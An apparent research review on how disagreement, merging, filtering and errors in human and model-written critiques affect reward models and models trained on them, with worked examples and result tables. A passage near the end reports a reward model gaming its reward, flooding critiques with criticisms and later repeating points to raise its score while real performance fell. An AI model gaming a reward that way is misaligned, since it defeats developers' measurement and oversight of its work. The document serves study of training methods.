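Merging can preserve a point that only one critic noticed. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (February 2026) merged critiques to make checklists for testing and training reward models. They gave GPT-5 a conversation, two responses and three annotators' comments from HelpSteer3. They told it to keep specific criticisms, merge duplicates, remove vague or subjective remarks, ignore conflicting statements, and list what it left out and why.

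The researchers also collected their own comments on 350 pairs of creative-writing responses, with three annotators per pair. Gemini 3 Flash merged the comments, removed overly general ones and resolved conflicts. The researchers then discarded the pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving 207. That 41% loss is large for creative writing, where people can reasonably prefer different things. An appendix describes review and aggregation rules for resolving disagreements, so it isn't clear which disagreements the researchers resolved and which led them to discard a pair.

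Merging would work well for the three rice critiques. None of them contradicts another, so the merged list would probably contain all five flaws, unless the model removed the complaint about tone as subjective. But if a fourth critic wrote that rice keeps safely for ten days, a model told to ignore conflicting statements might omit the response's most dangerous flaw, its incorrect storage time, because that one critic was mistaken.

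One of the paper's examples shows how merging can lose useful information. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first response suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains that this would have been a metaphor. The second response says the name Hurd is unfamiliar. One annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. Douglas Hurd was a minister in Thatcher's cabinet, and neither response mentions him, so the remark suggests an omission in both, but the model discarded it as extraneous when merging the critiques.

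The checklist for the same example includes a complaint that the first response doesn't directly refute the hypnosis claim, but that response states that Howe's comment "was not a claim that he had been hypnotized". The model also discarded a remark that the response names the right person, because another annotator had complained that the response doesn't point out the user's mistake. The response contains the words "Geoffrey Howe, not Geoffrey Hurd", so reading it would have resolved the conflict.

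These decisions can affect training. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 critique the two Thatcher responses. In the second of its four points, GPT-5 criticised the first response for mentioning Howe and not Douglas Hurd. That point matched nothing on the checklist, although a human annotator had noticed the same thing. The other three points matched. The researchers' training reward uses average precision, which adds up the precision at each matching point and divides by the number of points on the checklist. For this critique, it would be (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81, compared with 1 if the point about Douglas Hurd were removed.

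The researchers read 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the annotators' comments, which suggests that the checklists contain few invented points. A developer should also keep a list of discarded remarks, as these researchers did, and check a sample of them.

Even an accurate merged list hides how many critics made each point and whether anyone disputed it. In another example, about a television series, the model removed "The response is perfectly helpful" as subjective. Someone who reads only the resulting checklist can't tell that an annotator gave one of the responses the highest verdict. The developer can avoid most of this loss by recording the critics beside each merged point:

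- Ten days is too long to store cooked rice. (Raised by A and B; C accepts it.)
- The explanation of refrigerators is condescending. (Raised by B; A and C disagree.)

### Whether to keep disagreement

*A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) argues that disagreement between experts can be entirely appropriate. Researchers who study peer review with methods from psychological testing often assume that each submission has one underlying quality and that good reviewers should detect it. Reviewers do badly by that standard. In the studies Lee collected, the reliability of a single grant reviewer ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, compared with about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test.

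Lee objects, first, that editors may deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, such as a statistician and a subject specialist, who assess different parts of the work. Second, she argues that people can agree on a criterion but apply it differently. Medical researchers tend to look for novelty in trials that favour a new treatment over the standard one, while social scientists look for new effects. Critics can likewise differ over what counts as "helpful".

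She doesn't claim that all disagreement is reasonable, and she leaves open how much of it is. She also accepts that low agreement is a problem if the result depends on which reviewers are chosen. A developer who keeps conflicting critiques therefore still needs enough critics.

*Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* offers evidence that some differences between reviewers are useful. Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024) studied reviews of nearly 5,000 papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. They compared pairs of reviewers of the same paper so that differences between papers couldn't explain the results. They also adjusted for the reviewers' expertise and backgrounds.

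| Reviewers who differ in | Coverage | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Research topic | More of the paper's content | Less |
| Seniority | More kinds of criticism | Less |
| Network of co-authors | More kinds of criticism | Less |
| Organisation | No clear change | Less |
| Geographical location | No clear change | No clear change |

Seniority and co-authors had very small effects on coverage, less than 0.01 on the study's measures, compared with about 0.1 for topic. None of these differences was clearly related to how highly senior reviewers rated the reviews, so the extra variety is less likely to have come from poor reviews. The study measured what the reviews covered, not whether their criticisms were correct. For a developer, the results suggest that recruiting critics with different knowledge is more useful than recruiting from different places. A filter that keeps only the critics who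 agree most could undo some of that benefit.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in samples of preference data, and a single disagreement could have several. In HelpSteer2, differing tastes in length contributed to 44% of the disagreements they examined, formatting to 32%, errors in the responses to 24%, and ambiguous prompts to 22%. This casts doubt on the idea that large disagreements usually come from oversights, though preferring opposite responses isn't the same as giving very different verdicts. The researchers also inferred the causes from the data, so if an annotator preferred a long answer because they had missed its mistake, the disagreement could look like one about length.

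The case for reducing disagreement is that some of it is error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) added simulated noise to preference labels for summaries and dialogue. It found that performance could be highly sensitive to the amount of noise, and that filtering was the most effective remedy. But simulated noise doesn't reflect anyone's considered view, so the experiment can't show that filtering also helps when people disagree for good reasons.

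A developer may also have to choose one behaviour for everyone. Kraus and Kroll argue for preserving disagreement on subjective questions, but in their case study they had to choose between two filters that block controversial questions to a company's AI assistant. Eighty people judged questions that one filter blocked and the other allowed, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.21). For most questions, the judgements leaned towards needing a subjective or value-based answer, so the researchers chose the stricter filter. The survey gave them a better basis for the decision, but people who would have preferred the other filter still didn't get it.

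For most critique datasets, the best policy is to store everything and decide separately what to train on. Before training, the developer can correct false claims and fill in oversights, but keep disagreements about values and record how many people took each side. For preference data, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this simply by replacing the majority choice with the share of votes for each response, counting a tie as half a vote for each. If three people prefer one response, one prefers the other and one calls it a tie, the first response gets 3.5 / 5 = 0.70.

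The same calculation works for a single point in a critique if the developer has asked every critic about it. B's complaint about tone would get 1/3 and C's complaint about the citation 3/3. If the developer counted only the critics who raised each point, both would get 1/3, because silence would count as disagreement.

*Disagreements in peer review*, an essay on Lee's argument, warns that converting reviews to scores too early removes useful detail, and recommends that reviewers discuss their differences. Replacing critiques with a share such as 1/3 carries the same risk, so the developer should store both. Discussion is also worth trying, as long as the developer saves the original critiques first.

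### What a dataset should publish

Other researchers can check these decisions only if they can see what the developer started with. Kraus and Kroll cite reviews of research on language technology that found papers rarely report how they designed their tasks or analysed the results. A dataset of critiques should come with at least the following:

| What to publish | What others can check |
|---|---|
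| Every original critique, including excluded ones, with the reason for exclusion | Whether the filter removed true criticisms |
| A random identifier for each critic and any relevant background | Whether some groups' criticisms disappear more often |
| Every version of the instructions, with dates | Whether a change in the critiques followed a change in the task |
| Agreement and the number of critiques before and after each step | How much agreement rose through selection |
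| Adjudicators' decisions and reasons | Whether they settled facts or imposed a preference |
| For merged critiques, the prompt, the model version and the discarded remarks | Whether merging lost or distorted any points |

The HelpSteer2 paper gives a good example of reporting agreement by stage, with three sets of kappas. The later release of individual annotations was even more useful because it let other researchers study disagreements that couldn't be seen in the published averages.

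Information about critics can identify them, especially in a small group. Broad categories are usually enough, such as "trained in food safety" without an employer or a town. A developer who can't publish the excluded critiques for legal or privacy reasons can still publish how many there were and have an independent person check a sample.

The developer should also set aside a random sample of responses before any filtering, have new critics comment on them under the final instructions, and publish all the results. Agreement on that sample is the best guide to the agreement someone else would get using the same instructions on new responses.

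## How unreliable critiques affect trained models

Some errors will survive any filtering or merging, and their effect on the trained model depends on how the developer uses the critiques. The same false claim can turn up in the model's own critiques under one training method and do no harm under another.

### Imitating critics

Suppose ten people critique the rice response. Three of them notice that the cited page doesn't exist, and one wrongly claims that cooked rice keeps for ten days. A model that learns to imitate these critiques, and fits them perfectly, makes each point as often as the critics did:

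| Point | Critics who make it | Chance in one critique by the model | Chance in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 3 of 10 | 30% | 97% |
| False claim that rice keeps for ten days | 1 of 10 | 10% | 65% |
| A flaw that no critic notices | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |

Random omissions are therefore fairly easy to repair. If the developer samples ten independent critiques from the model and combines them, the result will almost always include the citation. It will also include the critiques' false claims, so someone has to check it. A developer who takes only the model's single most likely critique may never see the citation, because most critics left it out. Sampling more critiques does not recover a flaw that every critic missed.

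If the ten critiques were merged before training, the model would learn to mention the citation every time, and to repeat the false claim every time if the merged text kept it. A filter like HelpSteer3's, which favours verdicts close to the rest, could instead reduce the 30% rate to zero if the missing page made those three critics' verdicts harsher.

Real datasets rarely have ten critiques of one response, so the model mostly learns from critiques of similar responses. As a result, it can learn to make false criticisms from true ones. If 5% of cited pages don't exist and three critics in ten open the links, 1.5% of critiques of responses with a citation will complain about a missing page, all correctly. A model that can't open links, and can't tell good citations from bad ones without opening them, will learn to complain at the same rate but at random, so 95% of its complaints will be false.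 The developer should either let the model open links or leave out points that depend on checks it can't make. The codebook's evidence field records outside checks, which helps the developer find these points.

Models trained to imitate critiques seem to give better answers even when a fair number of the critiques are wrong. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained a small mathematics model on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o, then had it answer questions directly. It averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the same model trained on GPT-4o's answers. Yet roughly 20% of the 50 critiques the researchers inspected contained inaccuracies. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 52.0%, so better critiques probably help. But the two sets of critiques may have differed in detail as well as accuracy, and the researchers didn't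 report an error rate for GPT-4o-mini.

These scores measure answers, so they don't show whether the model repeats its critic's mistakes. One result hints that it does. When Wang and colleagues had models critique and revise their own answers, the results were worse than when the models answered directly. The critiques overlooked real errors or faulted correct solutions, and GPT-4o's critiques had both problems too. But models often judge their own work badly, so the training data may not be the cause.

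A model trained on critiques that all share a habit can carry that habit into its ordinary answers. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested the same kind of training on a model that already followed instructions well. The critiques ended with a conclusion such as "right" or "wrong", and the trained model began to end ordinary answers that way too. Its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. In Wang, Yue and Chen's study, the score on that benchmark rose slightly, but it started at only 26.6% and had much less room to fall. HelpSteer3 critiques all open with a verdict, so a developer who trains on them should check whether the model's ordinary answers start to open with one too.

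Using several critics can catch flaws that any one of them would miss. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024), models trained on critiques combined from several models outperformed those trained on any single model's critiques. But the critics were all models, so they may miss some of the same flaws, and combining their critiques can't correct for that.

### Training on revised answers

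A developer can also use critiques to produce better answers and train on those. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this with summaries of Reddit posts, building on a version they had tried in 2022:

1. A person writes a critique of the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. A language model uses the critique to write five revisions.
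3. A language model estimates how likely each revision is to have taken up the critique, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score.
4. The researchers train a model to write that revision when it sees only the original post.

Summaries from a model trained on 5,000 revisions beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained directly on human-written summaries.

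A false critique does harm here only if the reviser follows it and the selection step lets the result through. Earlier revisers often didn't follow critiques. Their revisions addressed a critique's main point 49.6% of the time when the reviser saw the critique. The rate was 30.8% when it didn't, because the reviser fixed some flaws unprompted. Picking the best of five raised the first figure to 57.4%. Current models follow instructions much more reliably, which makes good critiques more useful and false ones more harmful.

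The selection step can make false critiques better or worse, depending on what it selects for. Suppose that a tenth of the critiques make a false claim, and that each of the five revisions independently has an even chance of following it:

| How the developer picks a revision | False critiques that put an error into the training data | Share of all training examples affected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 5% |
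| One that follows the critique, if there is one | 97% | 9.7% |
| One without the error, if there is one | 3% | 0.3% |

Scheurer and colleagues selected revisions that incorporated the critique, which is the wrong test when the critique is false. Their selector was too weak to approach 97%, and revisions of the same answer tend to be similar, so the real differences would be smaller. But a selector better at finding such revisions would let through more errors from false critiques. The developer should have the selector also check the revision against the source or the facts.

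Omissions in a critique matter more when developers use the critique to revise a response than when they train a model to imitate it. If a critic of the rice response complains only about its length, the revision may be three sentences long and still recommend keeping the rice in the refrigerator for ten days. The developer then trains on that revision as an example of a good answer. With imitation, the developer would train on the critique itself, which omits the storage time but doesn't repeat the dangerous advice.

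Preferences that critics and evaluators share also go uncorrected. When people compared ways of choosing among the five revisions, they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65.0% of the time, and the model's choice to a random one 56.0% of the time. Longer summaries may have been better, since they can cover more of the post. But if critics and evaluators both overrate length, neither the critiques nor the evaluation will reveal it.

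The 2022 and 2023 studies also allow a rough comparison between uniform and varied critiques. In 2022 the researchers wrote the critiques themselves, and training on 100 of them was enough to beat an existing model. In 2023 many hired annotators wrote more varied critiques, and 100 were no longer enough. Selecting the revision whose embedding was closest to the critique's had worked in 2022 but did no better than chance in 2023.

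Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the difference in critiques explains much of this. That is plausible, but the researchers' own critiques also tended to state what the revision should include, which makes them easier to follow regardless of how consistent they are. The selection method also changed between the studies.

### Adding a separate reward

Unlike the previous methods, reinforcement learning provides a check on critiques, because the model's reward depends on the result. Ordinarily, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Song and colleagues added critiques to this process in two ways. In both, the model sees critiques only during training and must learn to give a better answer on its first attempt.

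In self-distillation, the model answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the revised answer more or less likely as a reply to the original question alone. The size and direction of the change depend on a weight, which is the revised answer's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts are correct, a correct revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25.

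The researchers compared each revision with first attempts. If they had compared it with the average revision instead, each weight would be 1 − 1 = 0 whenever the critiques worked so well that every revision was correct, and the model would learn nothing from those cases.

This reward limits the damage from bad critiques. If a false critique leads to a wrong revision, or a critique overlooks an error and the revision repeats it, the negative weight makes the model less likely to give that answer again. The bad critique wastes an attempt but doesn't train the model to make the mistake.

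However, this protection depends on what the reward checks. A reward that compares a number with the known solution will catch a wrong number. A reward model that scores the rice answer on clarity and tone but doesn't check the storage time may give full marks to a revision that follows a false critique. If the same model writes the critiques and awards the scores, it may well make the same mistake in both.

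In feedback modeling, the model learns from rewards and also learns to predict the critique of each answer. The reward doesn't filter these critiques, so the model learns to imitate false claims along with true ones. The errors could resurface if a developer has the model critique and revise its own answers after training. Song and colleagues tested such self-critique and found that it helped, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

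The table gives scores on the first attempt, with no critique available. The mathematics results come from models trained on one of the study's two mathematics datasets, and the other gave a similar pattern. The writing scores are out of 10.

| Task | Reward only | Reward, with critiques and second attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
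| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On most tasks, letting the model use critiques during training did little to improve its first attempts unless the training also included one of the new methods. The exception was Binary Matrix, where second attempts alone produced nearly all of the gain. The gains were large for puzzles and modest for mathematics.

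The content of the critiques mattered too. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict on whether the answer was correct. But the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so the results show the value of critiques from a much stronger model. The researchers did not test how much false critiques would harm training.

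### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a person's critique to judge a model's critique, whereas the methods above use critiques to improve answers. It trains a reward model that compares two responses, writes a critique and chooses the better response. Such models usually get a reward only for making the right choice. With only two options, a model can guess correctly, and the reward then reinforces whatever critique came with the guess.

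Wang and colleagues found that correct answers to mathematics problems very rarely came with flawed reasoning. The mismatch was much more common when models compared responses, and one small reward model wrote flawed critiques for 44% of its correct choices. The researchers therefore added a bonus for critiques that resemble a human one:

| Model's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
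| Wrong choice | 0 |
| Right choice, F1 with the human critique of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right choice, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The developer sets λ, the size of the bonus, between 0 and 1. Another model extracts the main points from both critiques, leaving out minor complaints, and calculates F1.

The rice example shows how much depends on which points count as main ones. Suppose critic A's critique is the human reference and a model wrote the critiques by B and C. If every point counts, C earns the bonus and B doesn't. If the two complaints coded as low severity, about length and tone, don't count, the result reverses:

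| Points counted | Critique | Points shared with A | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | B | 1 | 0.40 | no |
| All | C | 2 | 0.67 | yes |
| Without length and tone | B | 1 | 0.67 | yes |
| Without length and tone | C | 1 | 0.50 | no |

Every point in both critiques is sound, so neither result means that one critique is correct and the other flawed. When every point is counted, the critique that missed the dangerous storage time gets the bonus.

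Omissions in the human critique can also penalise a thorough model. If a model makes every point the person made plus some others, its F1 is above 0.5 only if it makes fewer than three times as many points. A model that lists all five flaws in the rice response when the person mentioned only one has an F1 of 0.33 and gets no bonus.

Training on a reward also treats rare criticisms differently from training by imitation. Suppose ten critics each name one flaw: five name the length, three the storage time and two the citation. An imitator mentions the citation in 20% of its critiques. A model that maximises the bonus learns to name the length and the storage time together, because that gives an F1 of 0.67 against eight of the ten critics. Adding the citation would lower its F1 to exactly 0.5 against all ten, which is too low to earn the bonus, so it learns never to mention the citation.

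The same mechanism removes false claims that only an occasional critic makes, which is an advantage over imitation. But it also removes rare insights, and if most critics make the same false claim, the model gets a bonus for repeating it.

The researchers tested the scoring on 49 model critiques that they had labelled correct or incorrect by hand. The version they adopted, which used GPT-5 mini and F1 on the main points, matched the label for 42, or 86%. With so few critiques, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 45 with the same method but cost more than seven times as much. When the models judged the critiques without seeing the human-written critiques, Gemini matched 36, GPT-5 mini 24 and GPT-4o mini 13.

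GPT-4o mini got 13 of 49 right, far worse than chance, probably because it accepted nearly every critique. If so, about three-quarters of the sample was labelled incorrect, and rejecting every critique would score about 73%. The 86% would then be less impressive than it seems. The test also can't show how the method treats sound critiques that differ from the human's unless the results list wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted critiques separately.

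Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the reward from the critique and the two responses, and the researchers kept retraining it as the reward model's critiques changed. This saves a lot of human work, but it also lets any bias in the HelpSteer3 critiques influence the other 78% of the data.

The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, show a small benefit from the critique reward. These are average accuracies across seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter version:

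| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.634 |
| No reward for critiques | 0.616 |
| Critique reward even when the choice is wrong | 0.628 |
| Reward predictor also trained on examples without human critiques | 0.633 |

The paper reports an average of 0.6481 for the full method, but the seven scores in that row average 0.634. The gain from rewarding critiques is therefore about 0.019, not 0.032. The full method still outscored the version without this reward on all seven benchmarks.

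Other results suggest that the critiques became more useful as well as more like the human ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited responses using only the critiques, 87.2% of its edited solutions to a set of programming problems were correct, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from a model rewarded only for its choices. The researchers also used each reward model to train another model. Judges preferred the responses of the model trained with the critique-based reward model 52.3% of the time and the other model's responses 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties.

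The trained model also used "unusable" and "incorrect" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of more targeted criticism, but it could also mean that the model picked up the critics' severity, and word counts can't distinguish between the two.

The model also learned to raise its reward without writing better critiques. When the researchers rewarded recall against the human critique, the model produced huge numbers of criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. F1 discourages this because unmatched points lower precision. During longer training with F1, however, the model began to repeat the same criticisms, so the researchers had the scoring model check for repetition first. With any other measure of overlap, dropping repeated points before matching would serve the same purpose.

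Judging a critique by its results avoids the need for a human reference. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where a critique can reach the right verdict through wrong steps. To address this, the paper has the model revise the answer several times using the critique, and bases the reward on how many revisions are correct. This improved both the answers and the critiques of a 7-billion-parameter model. With this method, B and C could both earn a reward for sound points that A never made. But someone has to be able to check the revised answers and compare them with revisions made without a critique.

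A reward model can also take a critique as input when it scores a response. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), training with model-written critiques made reward models more robust on difficult chat examples designed to mislead them. Here a false critique can do harm after training too, because the model uses a new critique for each response it scores.

### Experiments that change the critiques

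The most direct way to learn how bad critiques affect a model is to change only the critiques. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did this with their own training method. During training, the model sees a question, its own answer and a critique, and learns to reproduce a corrected answer written by a stronger model. After training, it sees only the question.

For about 10,000 problems, the researchers kept the questions, first answers and corrected answers the same and varied only the critique. It identified the actual error, came from an unrelated problem, or was a fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect and asking for a corrected one. They trained each version three times. The table adds up the three runs for the two smaller tests:

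| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 55.5% | 38 of 120 | 11 of 90 |
| From an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 22 of 120 | 6 of 90 |
| Fixed sentence | 54.0% | 32 of 120 | 7 of 90 |

Relevant critiques did best on all three tests, so the model was using their content. The researchers also conclude that irrelevant critiques are worse than uninformative ones because they mislead the model, but the evidence for this is thinner. On AIME24, the two differ by one correct answer across three runs. On AMC23, they differ by ten, but all three runs used the same 40 questions. On an easier benchmark, all three kinds of critique gave almost identical results.

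This experiment probably understates the harm from false critiques, because the corrected answers stayed the same. In practice, if a critic claims that rice keeps for ten days, the corrected answer may repeat the claim, and the model would then train on a wrong answer as well as a wrong critique. However, giving every problem an unrelated critique is a much cruder error than normally occurs. If critic D's comments about a bicycle tyre were attached to the rice response, for example, a developer could catch the mismatch by measuring text distance.

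In another experiment, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues varied how many of the model's first answers were correct. Average performance was highest, at 39.9%, when half were correct, compared with 38.6% when all were and 36.8% when none were. They report this as robustness to the quality of critiques, but they didn't vary the accuracy of the critiques, so the result doesn't show that the method can withstand false criticism.

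A model may learn to ignore a critic that is wrong often enough. *REFINER* (2023) describes a model that revises its reasoning using a critic's feedback. The researchers deliberately made the critic unreliable during training. When more than 75% of its feedback was noise, the model stopped using it, and even a perfect critic made no difference afterwards.

Whether filtering helps may depend on the training method. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* reports that reinforcement learning became unstable without the step that filtered comparisons of critiques. In the critique fine-tuning study, training worked well even though about a fifth of the critiques had errors. Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive because the model can learn to exploit errors in the reward, whereas a model trained by imitation only copies the errors in its data. The two studies differ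 in too many other ways to establish whether the training method explains their different results.

All of these experiments used critiques from models or programs, mostly on problems with a right answer. A wrong critique of a mathematics solution usually conflicts with something else in the training data, such as the correct answer. But if a critic mistakenly calls a friendly explanation condescending, there may be no way to show that the resulting revision is wrong, so the error would be harder to detect and perhaps easier for a model to learn.

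### What studies of preference labels can show

More research exists on errors in preference labels, including the simulated-noise study that favoured filtering. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh et al., 2024) compared a widely used preference dataset with the judgements of a group of reward models. Over a quarter of the data showed little or no agreement with the reward models, and models trained on a cleaned version did better. Disagreement with reward models doesn't prove that a label is wrong, though, because they can share biases with the people whose labels they learned from.

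Neither result establishes how many false critiques are acceptable. Random errors in preference labels partly cancel out, because a label can be wrong only by naming the worse response. If everyone prefers the first response but 20% of the labels are reversed at random, the first response still wins 80% of the comparisons, and collecting more labels makes the right order clearer. False claims in critiques have no opposites to cancel them, so if 10% of critiques contain one, a model trained to imitate the critiques will make false claims about 10% of the time, and adding more critiques with the same error rate won't help.

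The comparison works better for training that rewards agreement with human critiques. Rare, unrelated false claims tend to have little effect in this kind of training, because guessing them does not increase a model's reward. However, these methods still use preference labels. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a model that chooses correctly gets no reward for its choice or its critique when the label is wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that always chooses correctly and writes excellent critiques gets no reward in 10% of cases.

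The lesson about shared bias applies to every method. Critics who never open links or who trust confident writing would probably mislead a model in the same way as the biased coders in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations. But the best evidence for this still comes from labels rather than from models trained on critiques.

### Agreement between critics and the trained model

None of these experiments measured how well human critics agreed and then tested whether that agreement affected the trained model's behaviour. The link is therefore inferred from how the training methods work, tests with corrupted model critiques, and research on labels.

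Some studies come close to testing how unreliable critiques affect trained models. Scheurer and colleagues found that annotators agreed 70% of the time on which of two summaries was better, but this figure doesn't cover their critiques. Wang and colleagues used human critiques as a reward but didn't compare reliable ones with unreliable ones. McAleese and colleagues' untested suspicion about CriticGPT concerned agreement between people who compared critiques, not people who wrote them.

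A developer with five critiques of each response could run the missing experiment by training three models on one critique per response:

- one chosen at random
- the one that shares the most points with the other four
- the one that a careful checker considers most accurate and complete, whether or not the others agree with it

The chosen critiques should have about the same number of points, because longer ones overlap more by chance. Each model should then critique new responses with planted errors, and the developer should count the errors it finds and the false claims it makes. The planted errors should include some that critics usually miss, such as citations to sources that don't exist. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

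Selecting for agreement would be worth the effort if the model trained on the most typical critiques found more errors than the one trained on random critiques. If it made fewer false claims but also missed more of the unusual errors, the selection would be removing insights along with mistakes, and the developer would do better to pay for the critiques to be checked.
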